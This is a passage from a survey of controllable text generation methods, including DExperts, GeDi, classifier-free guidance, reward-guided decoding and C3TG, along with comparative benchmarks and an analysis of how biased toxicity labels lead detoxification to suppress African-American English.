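FUDGE had a weaker effect on formality. Yang and Klein guided a Spanish–English translation model with a classifier trained on formal and informal writing about entertainment. The average formality score rose only from 0.45 to 0.51, but the translations also came slightly closer to the reference translations. A separate model that rewrote the translations in a formal style reached 0.96 but lost much of the original meaning. Yang and Klein could have strengthened FUDGE by multiplying the classifier's output, as GeDi does with $\omega$, but chose not to because that departs from Bayes' rule.

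### Experts and anti-experts

DExperts also compares two small language models, but never turns the comparison into a class probability. Liu and colleagues fine-tune one copy of GPT-2 on text with the wanted attribute (the expert) and another on text with the opposite attribute (the anti-expert). If these models assign the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, the next token follows

$$\tilde p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{p^+(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{p^-(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

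with guidance strength $\alpha$. Before applying the ratio, the program discards the base model's least probable tokens, so the small models cannot bring back a word that the base model considers implausible.

In the film-review example, the ratios are 3 for "good", 1 for "cinematic" and about 0.11 for "awful". Film vocabulary cancels out, as in GeDi. With $\alpha=2$, "good" gets 99.6% of the probability, compared with 98% in GeDi. The difference grows for words that are much more likely under one class, because a class score cannot exceed 1. A word that is thirty times as likely under the positive code gets a score of 0.97 from GeDi, not much above the 0.75 for "good", while DExperts uses the full ratio of 30. GeDi's score also depends on all the text so far, so a text that is already clearly positive may need little further guidance, whereas DExperts applies the latest ratio with the same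 strength throughout.

For detoxification, Liu and colleagues trained the expert on about 1.4 million harmless comments and the anti-expert on 160,000 toxic ones. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless openings and counted how often at least one was toxic, according to Perspective. The rate fell from 52.0% for plain GPT-2 to 12.8% with DExperts, while perplexity rose from 25 to 32. GeDi reached 21.7%, with a perplexity of 60. About 650 toxic comments, or three minutes of training, were enough for DExperts to match GeDi's toxicity.

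Human judges saw a smaller difference. They compared pairs of single continuations and called the DExperts text less toxic only 10% more often than the other text. This is partly because a random continuation of a harmless opening is usually harmless, whereas the automatic test uses the most toxic of 25. The automatic test may also favour these methods, since the comments came from Jigsaw, the Google unit that makes Perspective. The human judges rated DExperts as fluent as GPT-2.

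Both small models help control sentiment. When both were used, a classifier rated 94.5% of continuations positive for neutral openings and 36.4% for openings that tend to lead to negative text. With only the negative anti-expert, these figures fell to 60.7% and 4.4%. Making negative words less likely still leaves plenty of neutral ones. When the positive expert generated text on its own, it did best on the negative openings, at 43.8%, but it turned nearly everything towards films.

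### Using the model as its own classifier

Classifier-free guidance needs no second model. It was first used in image generators, and *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to text. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt $c$ given a text $x$ is proportional to $p(x\mid c)/p(x)$. A language model can compute both terms, one with the prompt in its context and one without. Multiplying each token's unprompted probability by this ratio, raised to the power $\gamma$, gives the formula that Fan and colleagues used to exaggerate topic tags and Zhang and colleagues used to strengthen written requests. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary prompting. After the prompt "The dragon flew over Paris, France", guidance made words about dragons and Paris more likely and words such as "Queensland" and "1913" less likely.

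Sanchez and colleagues also replace the missing prompt with a *negative prompt*, which describes text to move away from. They tested this on the chatbot GPT4All, using its standard instruction as the negative prompt and a version that asked for, say, a sad response as the prompt to follow. At $\gamma=3$, people judged that the guided answer followed the instruction better 75% of the time, and it was just as relevant to the user's question. Relevance declined once $\gamma$ reached 4.

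In programming tests, strong guidance also reduced variety. With one attempt per problem, the smallest model solved 11.0% of the problems without guidance, 11.8% at $\gamma=1.1$ and 8.6% at $\gamma=2$. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 22.0% without guidance, 20.1% at $\gamma=1.1$ and 17.6% at $\gamma=2$. Guidance makes likely answers more likely, so a solution that the model would otherwise produce once in a hundred attempts may never appear.

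The method runs the model twice for each token, which roughly doubles the computation. Sanchez and colleagues found no significant difference between guidance and a model twice the size on five of nine benchmarks. Guidance did better on two of the other four and worse on two.

Classifier-free guidance needs no labelled texts, so the attribute means whatever the model already associates with the words of the prompt. The method cancels out whatever the two prompts have in common and strengthens everything else that changes with the request, presumably including side effects like those Cho and colleagues found, such as friendly answers becoming less professional.

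### From attributes to rewards

Methods that use a reward model in place of an attribute classifier generally choose the next token, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) explains, from

$$\tilde p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,\exp\bigl(w\,r(x_{1:t})\bigr)$$

where $r$ is the reward for the text so far and $w$ is the guidance strength. If the reward is the logarithm of a class probability, the exponential turns it back into that probability raised to the power $w$, which is GeDi's rule.

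Reward models usually learn from complete answers, so they also have trouble judging unfinished text. Controlled decoding, a method from 2023, handles this much as FUDGE does, by training a value function to estimate the final reward from the beginning of an answer. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) groups it with FUDGE and GeDi. GenARM, described in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, instead trains a reward model that scores each token.

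Value functions are still unreliable. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) trained one for controlled decoding on 10,000 prompts, with ten answers to each from a Llama 3 model. The Skywork reward model scored the answers. The value function failed to usefully predict the rewards of finished answers, and stronger guidance made the results worse. After the researchers rescored the same answers with another reward model, UltraRM, and retrained the value function, guidance brought almost no improvement. They tried several learning rates and network designs, including one that had worked in their other experiments, where a Qwen model wrote the answers. Success therefore seems to depend on the combination of language model and reward model.

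Computation also remains a constraint, so *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) evaluates only the base model's top candidates, as FUDGE does. Another way to reduce computation is to intervene only where the base model is uncertain about the next token. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* reports that this can bring strong gains while changing little of the text. The same paper describes a 2025 method by Pynadath and Zhang that uses the gradients of a sentiment classifier to choose a "bias token" for each position, then raises the probability of next tokens according to that choice.

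When a user wants answers that are both helpful and safe, someone must also decide how much weight each goal gets. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* calculates this weight from a safety limit instead of tuning it by hand. Any of the token-level methods can then use the combined score.

### Keeping several drafts

All the methods so far commit to each token as soon as they choose it, which can leave a text with no good ending. Sequential Monte Carlo, which Loula and colleagues use against this myopic sampling, keeps several drafts going at once. At each step, the program does the following:

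1. It extends every draft by a token.
2. It multiplies each draft's weight by a factor that depends on how much the new token improved the draft's prospects.
3. When the weights become very uneven, it draws a new set of drafts from the old one, choosing each in proportion to its weight.

Suppose four drafts have weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. The new set will contain, on average, 2.4 copies of the last draft, and the two lowest-weighted drafts will often disappear. The copies then continue in different ways. At the end, the program can weight each draft by a score for the finished text, which corrects earlier errors if at least one good draft has survived. With enough drafts, the results approach the exact distribution $p(x\mid a)$, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of drafts.

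Xefteri and colleagues used this method to match grammatical trees, and their syntactic tagger proposed suitable tokens so that the program wasted few drafts.

### Rewriting guided by a classifier

A classifier can score a complete draft instead of unfinished text, and the score can trigger another draft. *C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines this with token-level control of up to 17 attributes, such as joy, humour and professional tone.

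C3TG first writes a draft with several copies of Llama 2, each fine-tuned on text with one attribute. If the copies give the next-token distributions $Q_1,\dots,Q_n$ and the user gives them the weights $\lambda_i$, the program samples from

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto\prod_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(x_t\mid x_{<t})^{\lambda_i/\Lambda},\qquad\Lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i$$

This weighted geometric mean favours tokens that are likely under all the copies. It contains no opposite model, so the vocabulary of the training texts does not cancel out. With a single attribute, the formula reduces to the fine-tuned model alone.

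Classifiers then score the draft $x$ on every attribute, and the program computes an energy, for which lower is better:

$$E(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,|C_i(x)-T_i|+\sum_j\beta_j\,|C_j(x)-C_j(x_{\text{prev}})|$$

$C_i(x)$ is the score for attribute $i$ and $T_i$ is the level that the user requested. The second sum penalises changes from the previous draft, $x_{\text{prev}}$, in attributes that the current rewrite should leave alone. Another Llama 2 model turns the largest errors into a written request, for example to increase the humour slightly but keep the theme of courage. The process runs for up to three rounds. In one example, the opening sentence "Life is a journey, and every day presents new opportunities to grow" scored 0.50 for courage against a target of 0.90. By the third rewrite, the sentence was about flexing "our courage muscles" and had reached the target.

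On a set of short everyday stories, C3TG reached 90.4% attribute accuracy according to classifiers, compared with 89.5% for a written prompt alone. Its first drafts reached only 65.2%, so much of its accuracy came from rewriting. C3TG had a clearer advantage when attributes conflicted. When the target was fear at 0.7 and joy at 1.0, it missed the requested levels by an average of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for the written prompt. It also changed the other attributes less.

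C3TG's classifiers guide its rewriting, so classifier scores may overstate its performance. Five human raters scored C3TG and the written prompt almost equally for matching the requested attributes in the everyday stories, at 4.74 and 4.73 out of 5. They found C3TG more fluent, at 4.53 against 3.97. Li and colleagues compared C3TG with PPLM and several newer methods, but not with GeDi, FUDGE or DExperts.

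## The methods tested side by side

Researchers usually test a new method against a few older ones, using openings and classifiers they choose themselves. Lorandi and Belz mention three papers on sentiment control that each used a different set of openings and a different classifier, so nobody can tell from the published scores which method works best. Only a few tests compare several methods on the same task with the same judge, and their results differ on whether specialised methods beat a plain written request.

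### PPLM against CTRL

Dathathri and colleagues ran one of the first side-by-side tests in 2019. They showed annotators a PPLM text next to a CTRL text and asked which better fitted the requested attribute. Annotators could also answer "both" or "neither". PPLM scored slightly higher on topic (56.0% against 50.0%), and CTRL scored slightly higher on sentiment (76.7% against 70.0%).

These differences are too small to rank the methods. CTRL generated 100 texts for the topic test and 30 for the sentiment test, so PPLM's lead on topic is six texts and CTRL's lead on sentiment is two. PPLM's sentiment score varied by more than CTRL's lead, from 61.1% to 73.7%, depending on which method's texts the annotators saw next to PPLM's.

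The set-up helped each method in a different way. PPLM's attribute model picked the best of several samples for each opening, while CTRL had only one sample. CTRL benefited because the topic test left out military and space, for which it has no code. CTRL's results varied widely by topic. With the code "Christianity", all its texts on religion were on topic, but its average for the other four topics was 37.5%.

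An automatic classifier favoured CTRL on sentiment much more clearly, by 96.6% to 78.8%. The classifier was trained on film reviews, and CTRL's sentiment codes produce product reviews, which may have made CTRL's texts easier to classify. The classifier and the annotators disagreed far more about another model Dathathri and colleagues tested, a version of GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned with human feedback to write positive text. The classifier rated 77.8% of its texts as positive, but the annotators rated only 13.3% as positive.

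### Sentiment in book chapters

Krause and colleagues tested whether sentiment control works on text that isn't a review. They had GeDi, PPLM, CTRL and plain GPT2-XL continue 50 openings from book chapters, each at least 150 characters long. They also tested the smaller GPT-2 that guides GeDi, which was fine-tuned on film reviews, by having it write continuations on its own.

Annotators rated each text from 1 to 5 for how positive and how book-like it was, and noted whether it resembled a film review or an Amazon review. In each cell below, the first number is for texts meant to be positive and the second is for texts meant to be negative.

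| Method | Positivity | Book-likeness | Like a film review | Like an Amazon review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, no control | 3.18 | 4.18 | 3% | 8% |
| GeDi, mixed loss | 3.65 / 1.98 | 4.19 / 4.02 | 2% / 7% | 1% / 8% |
| GeDi, generative loss only | 3.85 / 1.85 | 4.11 / 3.62 | 2% / 16% | 9% / 7% |
| PPLM | 3.53 / 2.62 | 4.14 / 3.96 | 3% / 2% | 3% / 5% |
| CTRL | 2.86 / 2.90 | 3.81 / 3.64 | 10% / 4% | 29% / 32% |
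| Guide alone, mixed loss | 3.36 / 2.15 | 2.92 / 2.68 | 61% / 65% | 11% / 8% |
| Guide alone, generative loss only | 3.13 / 2.50 | 2.86 / 2.84 | 55% / 63% | 9% / 8% |

A method that controls tone well should produce a wide gap between the positivity ratings of its "positive" and "negative" texts. The gap is 1.67 points for GeDi with the mixed loss and 0.91 for PPLM. CTRL's "positive" texts were rated slightly less positive than its "negative" ones, so its codes had no useful effect on tone. However, the codes turned about 30% of the book openings into something like an Amazon review.

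CTRL had done better on sentiment in the earlier test, probably because the openings were shorter. After "The chicken", the model has little to go on except the code for a five-star review, but after 150 characters of a novel, the text itself is a strong guide to what should come next. When Krause and colleagues also combined CTRL's code for books with a rating, the positive and negative versions were usually identical for several sentences.

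The most informative comparison is between the guide on its own and the guide inside GeDi, because its network and training texts are the same in both. More than half of the texts the guide generated on its own resembled film reviews. When it only reweighted GPT2-XL's probabilities, that share dropped to between 2% and 16%, and sentiment control became stronger. GPT2-XL is also over four times the guide's size, which may partly explain why the texts became more like books, but hardly explains the drop in film reviews.

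GeDi's advantage over PPLM is less certain, because Krause and colleagues developed GeDi themselves and the two methods' ratings differ by only 0.12 points for positive requests. The researchers did try to run PPLM well, testing five step sizes and training its classifier on a different dataset when it learned poorly from the film reviews used for GeDi.

### Twelve systems on shared data

Lorandi and Belz ran the broadest comparison, covering 12 systems. They searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and kept systems for sentiment, topic or keyword control whose code and trained models were public. They then added CTRL, PPLM and two prompted chat models, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat.

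The systems continued 7,231 openings, of which 5,000 came from web pages and most of the rest from short stories and image captions. Each system generated three texts per opening for every requested sentiment or topic. Three classifiers scored each text, and the table gives the average of their scores. The table includes Prior CTG, a method derived from prefix-tuning, because it had the highest scores.

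| System | Sentiment | Topic | Seconds per text (sentiment / topic) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | not run | 40.6% | – / 1.93 | 14.4 |
| Prior CTG | 92.6% | 84.3% | 0.35 / 0.31 | 6.6 |
| DisCup | 91.5% | not run | 0.50 / – | 5 |
| PPLM | 73.8% | 72.1% | 37.42 / 11.71 | 1.5 |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% | 2.84 / 3.15 | 9.4 |
| DExperts | 50.4% | not run | 0.19 / – | 9.2 |
| Falcon 40B, instruction only | 79.8% | 45.9% | 1.37 / 1.35 | 83.6 |
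| Falcon 40B, two examples | 65.8% | 39.0% | 3.20 / 2.91 | 83.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, instruction only | 90.7% | 55.6% | 1.91 / 1.92 | 137.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, two examples | 82.1% | 51.1% | 2.41 / 2.41 | 137.9 |

#### A run that probably failed

DExperts scored 50.4%, about what a system that ignored the requests would score, since half were for positive text and half for negative. DExperts' developers had reported 95.4% on the same web openings. Lorandi and Belz list $\alpha=0$ among their settings for DExperts, which probably explains the low score. If $\alpha$ is the guidance strength, as in the DExperts formula, setting it to zero removes the two small models and leaves plain GPT-2.

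This run also affects one of the study's main findings. Lorandi and Belz compared their scores with the originally published ones wherever both existed for the same openings, which gave eight pairs from six systems. The correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant, which they take as a sign that published results can seriously misrepresent a system's abilities. Without the DExperts pair, the correlation rises to about 0.74.

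Some large differences remain, in both directions. BOLT, which adjusts next-token scores, fell from 80.1% to 64.9% on sentiment, while CAT-PAW, a relative of PPLM, rose from 49.1% to 76.5% on topic. The study gives reason for caution about published scores, but it has too few pairs to show how unreliable they generally are.

#### Speed and memory

The times per text are hard to compare because Lorandi and Belz kept each system's original settings, including its maximum length. The maximum was 20 tokens for DisCup and DExperts, 100 for GeDi and the prompted models, and 256 for CTRL. CTRL took ten times as long per text as DExperts, but slightly less time per token if both wrote up to their limits. PPLM was slow both per text and per token.

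Memory use depends mostly on the base model. PPLM needed so little because it ran on a small GPT-2, and it would need far more on a model the size of Llama 2. Still, GeDi and DisCup matched Llama 2's control of sentiment with less than a tenth of its memory, which is an advantage for anyone with limited hardware.

#### Do specialised methods beat prompting?

Lorandi and Belz's sentiment scores don't support their conclusion that specialised methods consistently outperform general-purpose language models. Llama 2 with a plain instruction scored 90.7%, within two points of the best system. It beat four of the seven specialised methods, or three of six if DExperts is excluded.

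Prompting with examples did worse, but the examples were poor. For the web openings, the prompt used a sentence about the cooling of the Moon's interior as its example of positive sentiment, and one about the size of a company's sail as its example of negative sentiment. Neither has any clear sentiment, and both also served as examples of topics and keywords. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well good examples would work.

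The case for specialised methods looks stronger on topic, where GeDi scored 84.0% and Llama 2 scored 55.6%. However, all three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, the same collection of news articles that Krause and colleagues used to train GeDi's topic guide, so GeDi had learned the same distinctions that the classifiers used to score it.

The prompts for the prompted models identified the topic only by name, as in text "with a World topic" or "with a Business topic". In AG News, "World" means international affairs, but the prompt doesn't define it that way, and the meaning is especially unclear when the opening is the first line of a story about someone's laptop. The prompted models did worst on World and Business, which suggests that part of the gap comes from unclear labels rather than weak control, though the scores can't separate the two.

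Other topic scores are not comparable either. PPLM has no word lists for world affairs, sport or business, so its 72.1% covers only science and technology, the easiest topic for all the systems. CTRL has no code for world affairs, and Lorandi and Belz had to use its "Fitness" code for sport.

The clearest advantage for a specialised method is in including keywords, because a program can check for them without a classifier. C BART, which inserts and replaces words until the requested ones are present, included all four keywords in every text, compared with 27.6% of texts for Llama 2.

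When the request combined a sentiment with a topic, Prior CTG satisfied both in 53.9% of its texts, PPLM in 51.9% and Llama 2 in 48.4%. Prior CTG had to handle all four topics, while PPLM again wrote only about science and technology. Another system, Multi CTG, scored 12.5%, the same as guessing among eight combinations, so its run may also have failed. Labroo and colleagues note that methods such as GeDi and FUDGE can in principle combine several attributes by giving each its own weight, but that researchers have rarely tested how the attributes interfere with each other. Lorandi and Belz did not run GeDi on this task.

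Falcon 40B and Llama 2 both date from 2023, so they are a weak test of what prompting can do now. The study also has no human ratings, and a text can pass all three classifiers and still be awkward or repetitive. GeDi and DisCup scored lower than Llama 2 on SLOR, the study's measure of fluency.

### Human ratings of prompted models

Human judges reached the opposite conclusion in an earlier study. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (Ashok and Póczos, 2024) compared prompting with FUDGE, DExperts and two other guided methods on models with 7 billion parameters. For most tasks, each method continued 50 openings. Three people rated every text from 1 to 10 for fluency and for how well it met the request. One of the researchers also wrote continuations as a human baseline.

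These are the ratings for meeting the request with the model Mistral 7B:

| Method | Avoiding toxicity | Positive sentiment | World news |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 6.48 | 7.26 | 6.79 |
| FUDGE | 7.38 | 7.63 | 7.14 |
| DExperts | 7.22 | 7.39 | 7.20 |
| Prompt, instruction only | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 |
| Prompt, two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 |
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 |

In the first two columns, the uncontrolled and guided texts come from base Mistral, and the prompted texts from the version trained to follow instructions. That training doesn't explain the whole difference in scores, because FUDGE scored about the same with both versions.

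Prompting did best on all three tasks and roughly matched the human writer. It also beat FUDGE on a 7-billion-parameter Falcon, a much smaller model than the Falcon that did badly in Lorandi and Belz's test. On the world news task, people judging by the ordinary meaning of the words thought the prompted model stayed on topic. This fits the idea that the AG News labels put prompting at a disadvantage in the other study.

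However, the ratings are close together. Even uncontrolled text got 7.26 out of 10 for positive sentiment, so most of the scale went unused, and the gap between FUDGE and the plain instruction is about half a point. Ashok and Póczos did not test GeDi, PPLM or CTRL, so their results show that prompting is at least competitive on tone and topic, but not that it beats every specialised method.

Ashok and Póczos, like Lorandi and Belz, found prompting weaker on exact constraints. When they asked for exactly five words, only 12% of the prompted outputs had five. When they asked for exactly two verbs, no outputs had two, whether they came from prompting or from the guided method tested on this task.

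### Prompting against steering and fine-tuning

Recent studies mostly compare prompting with activation steering and fine-tuning, and leave out the methods of 2019 to 2021. In the best-known test, AxBench by Wu and colleagues, a model must work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 example answers that contain it, and the trained methods learned from these, in most cases together with 72 ordinary answers.

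A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it expresses the concept ($c$), whether it follows the instruction ($i$) and whether it is fluent ($f$). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$S=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{i}+\frac{1}{f}}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any question makes the whole score zero, so a method can't score well by mentioning the bridge in every sentence and ignoring what the user asked.

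| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning of activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | not run |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning of weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering direction) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

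Prompting ties with the best form of fine-tuning on the smaller model and is far ahead of it on the larger one. Most of the other methods gain little or nothing from the larger model. Prompting relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, so it works better when that ability improves. This is another reason to doubt that results from 2023 models still hold.

Jørgensen and Hansen chose better autoencoder features, but these only came close to LoRA, which scored well below prompting, so the top of the ranking does not change. AxBench also measures something rather different from control of tone. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from automatic descriptions of autoencoder features, many of which concern particular words. Making a model mention a bridge in an answer about cooking is not much like making the answer polite.

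*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) covers attributes closer to the usual ones, including sentiment and personality, at three levels of detail. On a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, prompting scored around 3.0 at every level. The difference-of-averages vector scored 2.76 for the broadest requests but only 0.07 for the most specific, and a steering vector trained directly on data fell from 2.94 to 1.72. For broad requests, steering could match or beat prompting. Adding examples improved prompting further, unlike in Lorandi and Belz's test, where the examples were poor.

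*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) reviews such comparisons and likewise describes prompting as a strong baseline that often controls text better than steering for the same loss of quality. But the tests generally assume a cooperative user. Under the adversarial text in *Steerable by Design*, training on tags held up far better than prompting.

None of these newer studies includes GeDi or CTRL, so nobody has directly compared the older methods with a current prompted model. The evidence favours prompting for tone and topic when a capable model is available, and specialised methods for exact constraints and small models.

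### What each family needs

The best-scoring method is not always available. People who can only send text to a commercial service have to use a written prompt. Those with a small open model and a few thousand labelled comments may do better with GeDi or DExperts. GeDi also requires the guide and the base model to divide text into the same tokens, so a guide built for GPT-2 won't work with most newer models.

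| Family | Data for an attribute | Access to the base model | Computation | Adding a new attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional language model (CTRL) | Large training corpus with a code on every text | Full control of training | Very costly to train, but ordinary speed in use | Train the model further on newly coded text |
| Written prompt | None, or a few examples | Text in and out | No training, but works best on large models | Write a new request |
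| Soft prompt (prefix-tuning, DisCup) | Labelled texts, or a classifier and unlabelled texts | Gradients in training, and learned vectors as input in use | Short training and nearly ordinary speed | Train a new prompt |
| Gradient guidance (PPLM) | A word list or labelled texts | Activations and gradients for every token | Several forward and backward runs per token | Write a list or train a very small classifier |
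| Steering vector | Contrasting prompts or texts | Activations | One addition per steered position | Compute a new vector |
| Token reweighting (GeDi, DExperts) | Texts with and without the attribute | Next-token probabilities | Two runs of a small model per token | Train a new guide, though GeDi can accept some new topic words without training |

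## How biased labels reach the generated text

A detoxification method can follow its classifier perfectly and still damage harmless text, if biased labels taught the classifier what "toxic" means. Xu and colleagues make this argument about two kinds of text. One is African-American English (AAE), a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans speak. The other is text that mentions minority groups. Their argument has four steps:

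1. In the datasets used to train toxicity classifiers, the label "toxic" is unusually common on text that contains AAE or words such as "gay" and "Muslim".
2. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the words as signs of toxicity.
3. Guidance makes text less likely when the classifier gives it a high toxicity score, so it steers the model away from harmless AAE and harmless mentions of minorities.
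4. Stronger guidance steers the model further away.

The link in the first step is a *spurious correlation*, meaning it holds in the training data but isn't part of what makes text toxic. Earlier studies of toxicity classifiers had supported the first two steps, and Xu and colleagues tested the other two on GPT-2.

### Annotators who misread a dialect

Some of the labels are wrong because the people who assign them are often unfamiliar with African American English (AAE), a problem called annotation bias. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) looked for this bias in two collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, both labelled by crowdworkers. A program estimated from each tweet's vocabulary how likely it was to be AAE or White-Aligned English (WAE), the variety associated with white Americans. The probability of AAE correlated with the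 label "offensive" in the smaller collection (0.42) and with the label "abusive" in the larger one (0.35).

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection and checked its errors on tweets it had not seen:

| Measure | AAE | WAE |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly classed as offensive (smaller collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Wrongly classed as abusive (larger collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Overall accuracy (smaller collection) | 94.3% | 87.5% |
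| Overall accuracy (larger collection) | 81.4% | 82.7% |

Accuracy does not reveal the problem, because a classifier that reproduces biased labels scores well when the test labels come from the same source. In the smaller collection, the classifier was even more accurate on AAE, presumably because most of the AAE tweets were labeled "offensive" and it predicted that label often.

Sap and colleagues also found a similar disparity without using the program that guessed the dialect. They ran the classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey, and tweets by African American participants were about 1.5 times as likely to be classed as offensive as those by white participants. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a review from 2026, describes a similar study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, who found higher rates of predicted abuse for AAE with all five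 Twitter datasets they tried.

Sap and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons assume the average AAE tweet is no more toxic than the average WAE tweet. Scoring individual sentences avoids this assumption. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although AAE speakers understand the second sentence as harmless.

An experiment with annotators also avoids it, because it compares judgements of the same tweets. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, with 0 for no, 0.5 for maybe and 1 for yes. AAE tweets averaged 0.55 when workers had no further information, and 0.44 when the instructions either named the tweet's dialect or asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming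 prejudiced. Still, the ratings depend on what the annotator knows about the speaker.

Toxicity labels also seem to depend on what the annotator believes. A later study by Sap and others, which *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises, found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language that way.

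### Correct labels on a skewed sample

A classifier can also learn a spurious correlation from sampling bias, even when every label is correct. People often direct abuse at minorities, so a collection of online comments may contain many insults with the word "gay" and few ordinary sentences with it.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found it in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test sample were toxic. If that share also holds for the training data, the proportion of comments with "gay" that were toxic is

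$$\frac{0.03\times 0.096}{0.005}\approx 0.58$$

A classifier that saw only this word would therefore do best to guess "toxic". Early versions of the classifier gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The imbalance varied by word. "Muslim" was twice as frequent in toxic comments as in comments overall, while "atheist" was slightly less frequent in them.

More careful annotators could correct the labels on AAE, but they would not change the Wikipedia labels, because those comments really are insults. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) adds another possible cause of bias, the mix of people who use a site and write its comments.

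### How guidance strength amplifies a small difference

Since GeDi raises class scores to the power of its guidance strength ω, it multiplies the odds of a word with the non-toxic score $s_1$, relative to a word with the score $s_2$, by

$$\left(\frac{s_1}{s_2}\right)^{\omega}$$

As an invented example, suppose that a harmless word common in AAE scores 0.60 and its WAE equivalent scores 0.95, a ratio of 0.63. At ω = 0.3, guidance multiplies the odds of the AAE word by 0.87, a change few readers would notice. At ω = 30, GeDi's recommended setting, it multiplies them by about one millionth.

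A score of 0.60 still means the text is more likely harmless than toxic. A moderation system that removes comments above a 50% probability of toxicity would not remove this word, but strong guidance makes it almost impossible to generate. GeDi's vocabulary filter can remove the word completely. The effect is weaker in a long text.

In PPLM, the equivalent setting is mainly the size of the gradient steps, and in fine-tuning it is the length of training. Xu and colleagues reported that stronger detoxification widened the gap between dialects with every method they measured.

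### Detoxifying GPT-2

Xu and colleagues applied four methods to the 345-million-parameter GPT-2: fine-tuning on non-toxic text, PPLM, GeDi, and a filter that picks the least toxic of ten outputs. They trained all four on Civil Comments, a large set of online comments, each labeled for toxicity by several annotators. They left out comments that 10% to 50% of annotators had called toxic, so disagreement among annotators can't explain much of the result.

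The dialect test used pairs of tweets from earlier work by Groenwold and others. Each pair consists of an AAE tweet and a WAE version with the same content. A third set contained 1,000 non-toxic tweets, each with at least one of 26 words for minority groups.

#### Perplexity on human-written tweets

The first test measured the perplexity of these tweets under each controlled model. Toxic tweets became much harder to predict, as intended. Non-toxic WAE tweets also became somewhat harder to predict, and non-toxic AAE tweets and tweets that mention minorities disproportionately so. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic WAE tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities.

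With GeDi, the researchers varied ω and compared perplexity on the two dialects. Without guidance, perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on WAE. As ω rose, the ratio climbed to almost 400. In the main perplexity test, they used an ω of 0.3 because the recommended setting of 30 made perplexities nearly infinite.

The formula for perplexity, which averages the logarithms of the token probabilities, helps explain ratios this large. If guidance makes one word in a 20-token tweet a million times less likely, the tweet's perplexity doubles. If it does this to five words, perplexity rises about 32-fold. A tweet in AAE can easily contain several words or spellings that mark the dialect.

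#### Continuations judged by people

In the second test, the models continued the first half of 50 AAE tweets and 50 WAE tweets with 30 more tokens. Three crowdworkers compared each continuation with one from plain GPT-2 and judged which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which was more relevant and which was closer in style.

All four methods reduced toxicity, but they also reduced quality. Even on WAE, more than 80% of annotators found GeDi's text less relevant than plain GPT-2's, and only fine-tuning avoided a loss of fluency. The results were consistently worse for AAE, especially in relevance. Annotators judged GeDi's text more relevant than GPT-2's only half as often after AAE openings as after WAE openings.

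In one pair, the speaker confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman. GeDi continued the WAE version in readable English, with "so I said that she shouldn't wear", but continued the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

Xu and colleagues describe two harms that could follow. AAE speakers might have to switch to WAE to get good results from a product. A model might also avoid certain subjects, like Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. They expect similar failures with other attributes, since sentiment datasets also have racial biases. They also expect them with prompts and conditional language models, which they did not test.

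### Filtering the training data of a larger model

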